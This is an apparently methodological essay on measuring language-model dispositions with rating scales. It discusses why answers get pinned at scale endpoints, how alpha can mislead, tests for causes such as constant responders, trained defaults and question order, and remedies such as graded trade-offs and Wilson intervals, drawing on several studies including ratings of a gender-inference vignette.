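Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told two models about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. A Person X had said the man was more likely than the woman to be a doctor, and the models rated this person from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. Each model gave 210 responses at temperature 1. The human answers came from an earlier study.

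| | Alpha | Standard deviation of average rating | Lowest rating on all four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.915 | 1.41 | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.876 | 0.33 | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not calculated | 0.02 | 99.5% |

Vitali and Banaji give "No variance" as the reason for the missing alpha, but 99.5% of 210 is 209, so one response differed. Their reported standard deviation and test statistic fit a response with one rating of 2 and three of 1. Alpha would then be exactly 0, but it would be 1 if that response had contained four 2s. They were right to omit alpha, since a reader who saw 0 next to GPT-4o's 0.876 might have concluded that Claude's judgments were incoherent.

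The same four items gave Claude very different alphas when Person X's claim was about other jobs:

| Job | Standard deviation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Butcher | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Construction worker | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Firefighter | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The highest alpha, 0.95, probably reflects disagreement between conversations. Before rating Person X, Claude said which claim it agreed with. In 61% of the firefighter conversations it agreed that the man was more likely to have the job, and it probably rated Person X higher in those. If so, alpha was highest in the case where Claude was least consistent from one conversation to the next.

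### Why an answer might be pinned

An answer that never changes can have several causes, and you cannot tell which from a reliability coefficient. The table gives a test for each main cause.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm disposition | Add a growing cost to the preferred answer, and try another instrument | The answer holds at low costs and recurs in the other instrument |
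| Trained default or refusal | Keep the structure of the question and replace the sensitive topic | The answer changes with the topic alone |
| Scale too short | Have the model choose between two things it gave the same top rating | It reliably prefers one |
| Item too easy | Put the item to a varied group of models and people | Nearly all of them give the same answer |
| Low temperature | Repeat the item at temperature 1 | Other answers appear |
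| Constant responder | Reverse the item or swap the labels | The same number or label comes back |

Before running these tests, the researcher should change whatever comes before the question. Vitali and Banaji asked Claude what share of nurses perform surgery, then asked for the chance that a person who had performed surgery was the doctor. Claude answered 100% to the second question in all 210 conversations. When they reversed the order, its median answer to the question about the doctor was 95%. After saying that no nurses perform surgery, Claude could hardly answer anything but 100%, so its certainty came at least partly from the order of the questions.

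The floor effect in Kocielnik and colleagues' study also depended on which questions opened the conversation. It appeared after questions about judging independently, but the scores covered the whole scale after questions about deferring to others when uncertain.

A constant responder is the easiest cause to detect. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, five of the 56 models gave a single number throughout the personality inventory: TildeOpen 30B, Ministral 8B, SmolLM3 3B and the one-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. If a model always answers 5 on a 1-to-5 scale, a questionnaire with only forward items gives it the highest possible score on every trait. With equal numbers of forward and reverse items, its trait score is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 2, the largest value the scale allows.

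Some models give constant answers on only one instrument. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, for example, every usable exchange rate from Claude Opus 4.8 was zero, although its answers varied on other instruments. Claude also refused many of the study's questions outright, so the zeros may be a numerical way of declining to trade. To test this, a researcher could ask Claude for an exchange rate between ordinary goods, such as tea and coffee. If it gave sensible rates for these, the topic would be a more likely cause of the zeros than the format.

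A trained default is harder to distinguish from a firm disposition, because training shapes both. But answers that come from a firm disposition should depend on relevant details, such as how much harm a lie would do, while a default may depend on little more than a sensitive word or a familiar kind of question.

For some models, a researcher can also compare the instruction-trained version with the base model it was made from. An answer pinned only in the instruction-trained version probably comes from that training. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 answers to each of its short scenarios and found that the instruction-trained models' answers varied less than people's, while the base models' answers varied more. But the base models gave many unusable answers, so some of their variety may come from confusion about the task. Companies also often do not release the base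 versions of their best models.

These tests rule out some explanations of Claude's ratings of Person X. The temperature was 1, so low temperature was not the cause. Claude's average rating rose from 1.00 for the doctor claim to 2.39 for the firefighter claim, so Claude was not giving every claim the same rating. Among people, 72% gave at least one rating above the minimum, so the item was not so easy that everyone gave the same answer.

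A different measure, in which the models shared an imaginary sum of money, gives some support to the idea that Claude's disposition is firm. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who thought the man was more likely to be the doctor, and 15 cents to one who thought the two were equally likely. GPT-4o gave them about 14 cents and 15 cents, although it had also rated the first Person X harshly.

But Claude rated the claim about butchers almost as harshly as the one about doctors, giving it an average of 1.06, compared with 3.48 from people. This looks more like a default reaction to claims about gender and jobs. We can't tell from this experiment, because every Person X with a low rating had made that kind of claim. A good follow-up would have Person X make the same kind of inference from something less sensitive, such as the town where someone lives.

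### Remedies and their limits

If a model always prefers honesty, the researcher can use a graded trade-off, attaching a penalty to honesty and raising it until the answer changes. Two models that always choose honesty when there is no penalty may switch at very different penalties. A trade-off can also be pinned. If the model never switches, the researcher can report only that its switching point lies beyond the end of the scale. In Hung's study of AI preferences, one way of calculating the point at which a model gave up its reward was undefined in such cases, and using it would have discarded 30% of all the study's scores. A trade-off also differs from the original question, and may partly measure how closely the model follows the instruction to earn a reward.

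Harder items leave more room for disagreement. Almost any model will agree that "Honesty is important", so we learn little from asking. Models are more likely to differ on whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth on the morning of their wedding. Researchers should choose harder items using a separate set of models. Otherwise, the items may be ones that just happened to divide the models in the study. Harder items do not help with a constant responder, and they can change what is being measured, for example from honesty to white lies.

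More informative prompts may not help either if a model avoids part of the scale. Song and Hong told 25 of their personas that they had not used the internet in the past month. These personas chose the lowest category for only 17% of the PC items, while real people who reported the same thing chose it for 78%. Reversing the order of the categories made almost no difference. Song and Hong sampled at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely answers, but they point out that the model's reasoning before each answer may have narrowed its choices. They did not test higher temperatures.

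Models produce text in pieces called tokens, and a single digit is usually one token. If the software provides token probabilities, a researcher can see differences that sampling would miss. One model might answer 7 with a probability of 0.96 and another with a probability of 0.9999. Their log-odds are 3.2 and 9.2, but both could easily answer 7 on 20 draws out of 20, a result consistent with giving other answers up to about 14% of the time. However, a constant responder also has token probabilities, and a large difference in log-odds between two models that almost always answer 7 may have no practical consequences. This method also does not work for answers that follow long reasoning.

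Every study that uses a rating scale should report how many answers fall at each end, and how many respondents give an end answer to every item. These counts are easy to compute and show both too many extreme answers, as with Claude, and too few, as with the Korean personas. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models gave the highest possible rating 37.3% of the time when rating their confidence in their own performance, but chose the least-effort end of the scale only 6.0% of the time when rating the effort a task needed. Confidence also predicted correct answers better on tasks where the ratings varied more, which suggests that crowding at the top made confidence a worse predictor.

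Endpoint shares measure how much answers crowd at the ends of a scale, but not why. They need to be compared with those of people or other models, because a large share may reflect an easy question whose right answer is at an endpoint. They are of no use for two-option items, where every answer is at an end.

Unlike a reliability ratio, a standard error does not depend on how much the models in a study differ, and a researcher can use it to calculate the smallest difference the study could detect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calculates this difference for several benchmarks scored by a language model. With 30 items, one judge and one run, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark, for the difference to be detectable. A gap of 0.3 points therefore means very little.

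For pinned answers, it is better to report the share of other answers with a Wilson interval. For example, 209 of Claude's 210 responses about Person X gave the lowest rating on every item, and the long-run share of other responses is probably between 0.1% and 2.6%. This is clearer than any value of alpha, but the scale still can't measure differences beyond its endpoints. If two models average 6.98 and 6.99, a small standard error can show that the averages differ, but not how differently the models would act when honesty has drawbacks.
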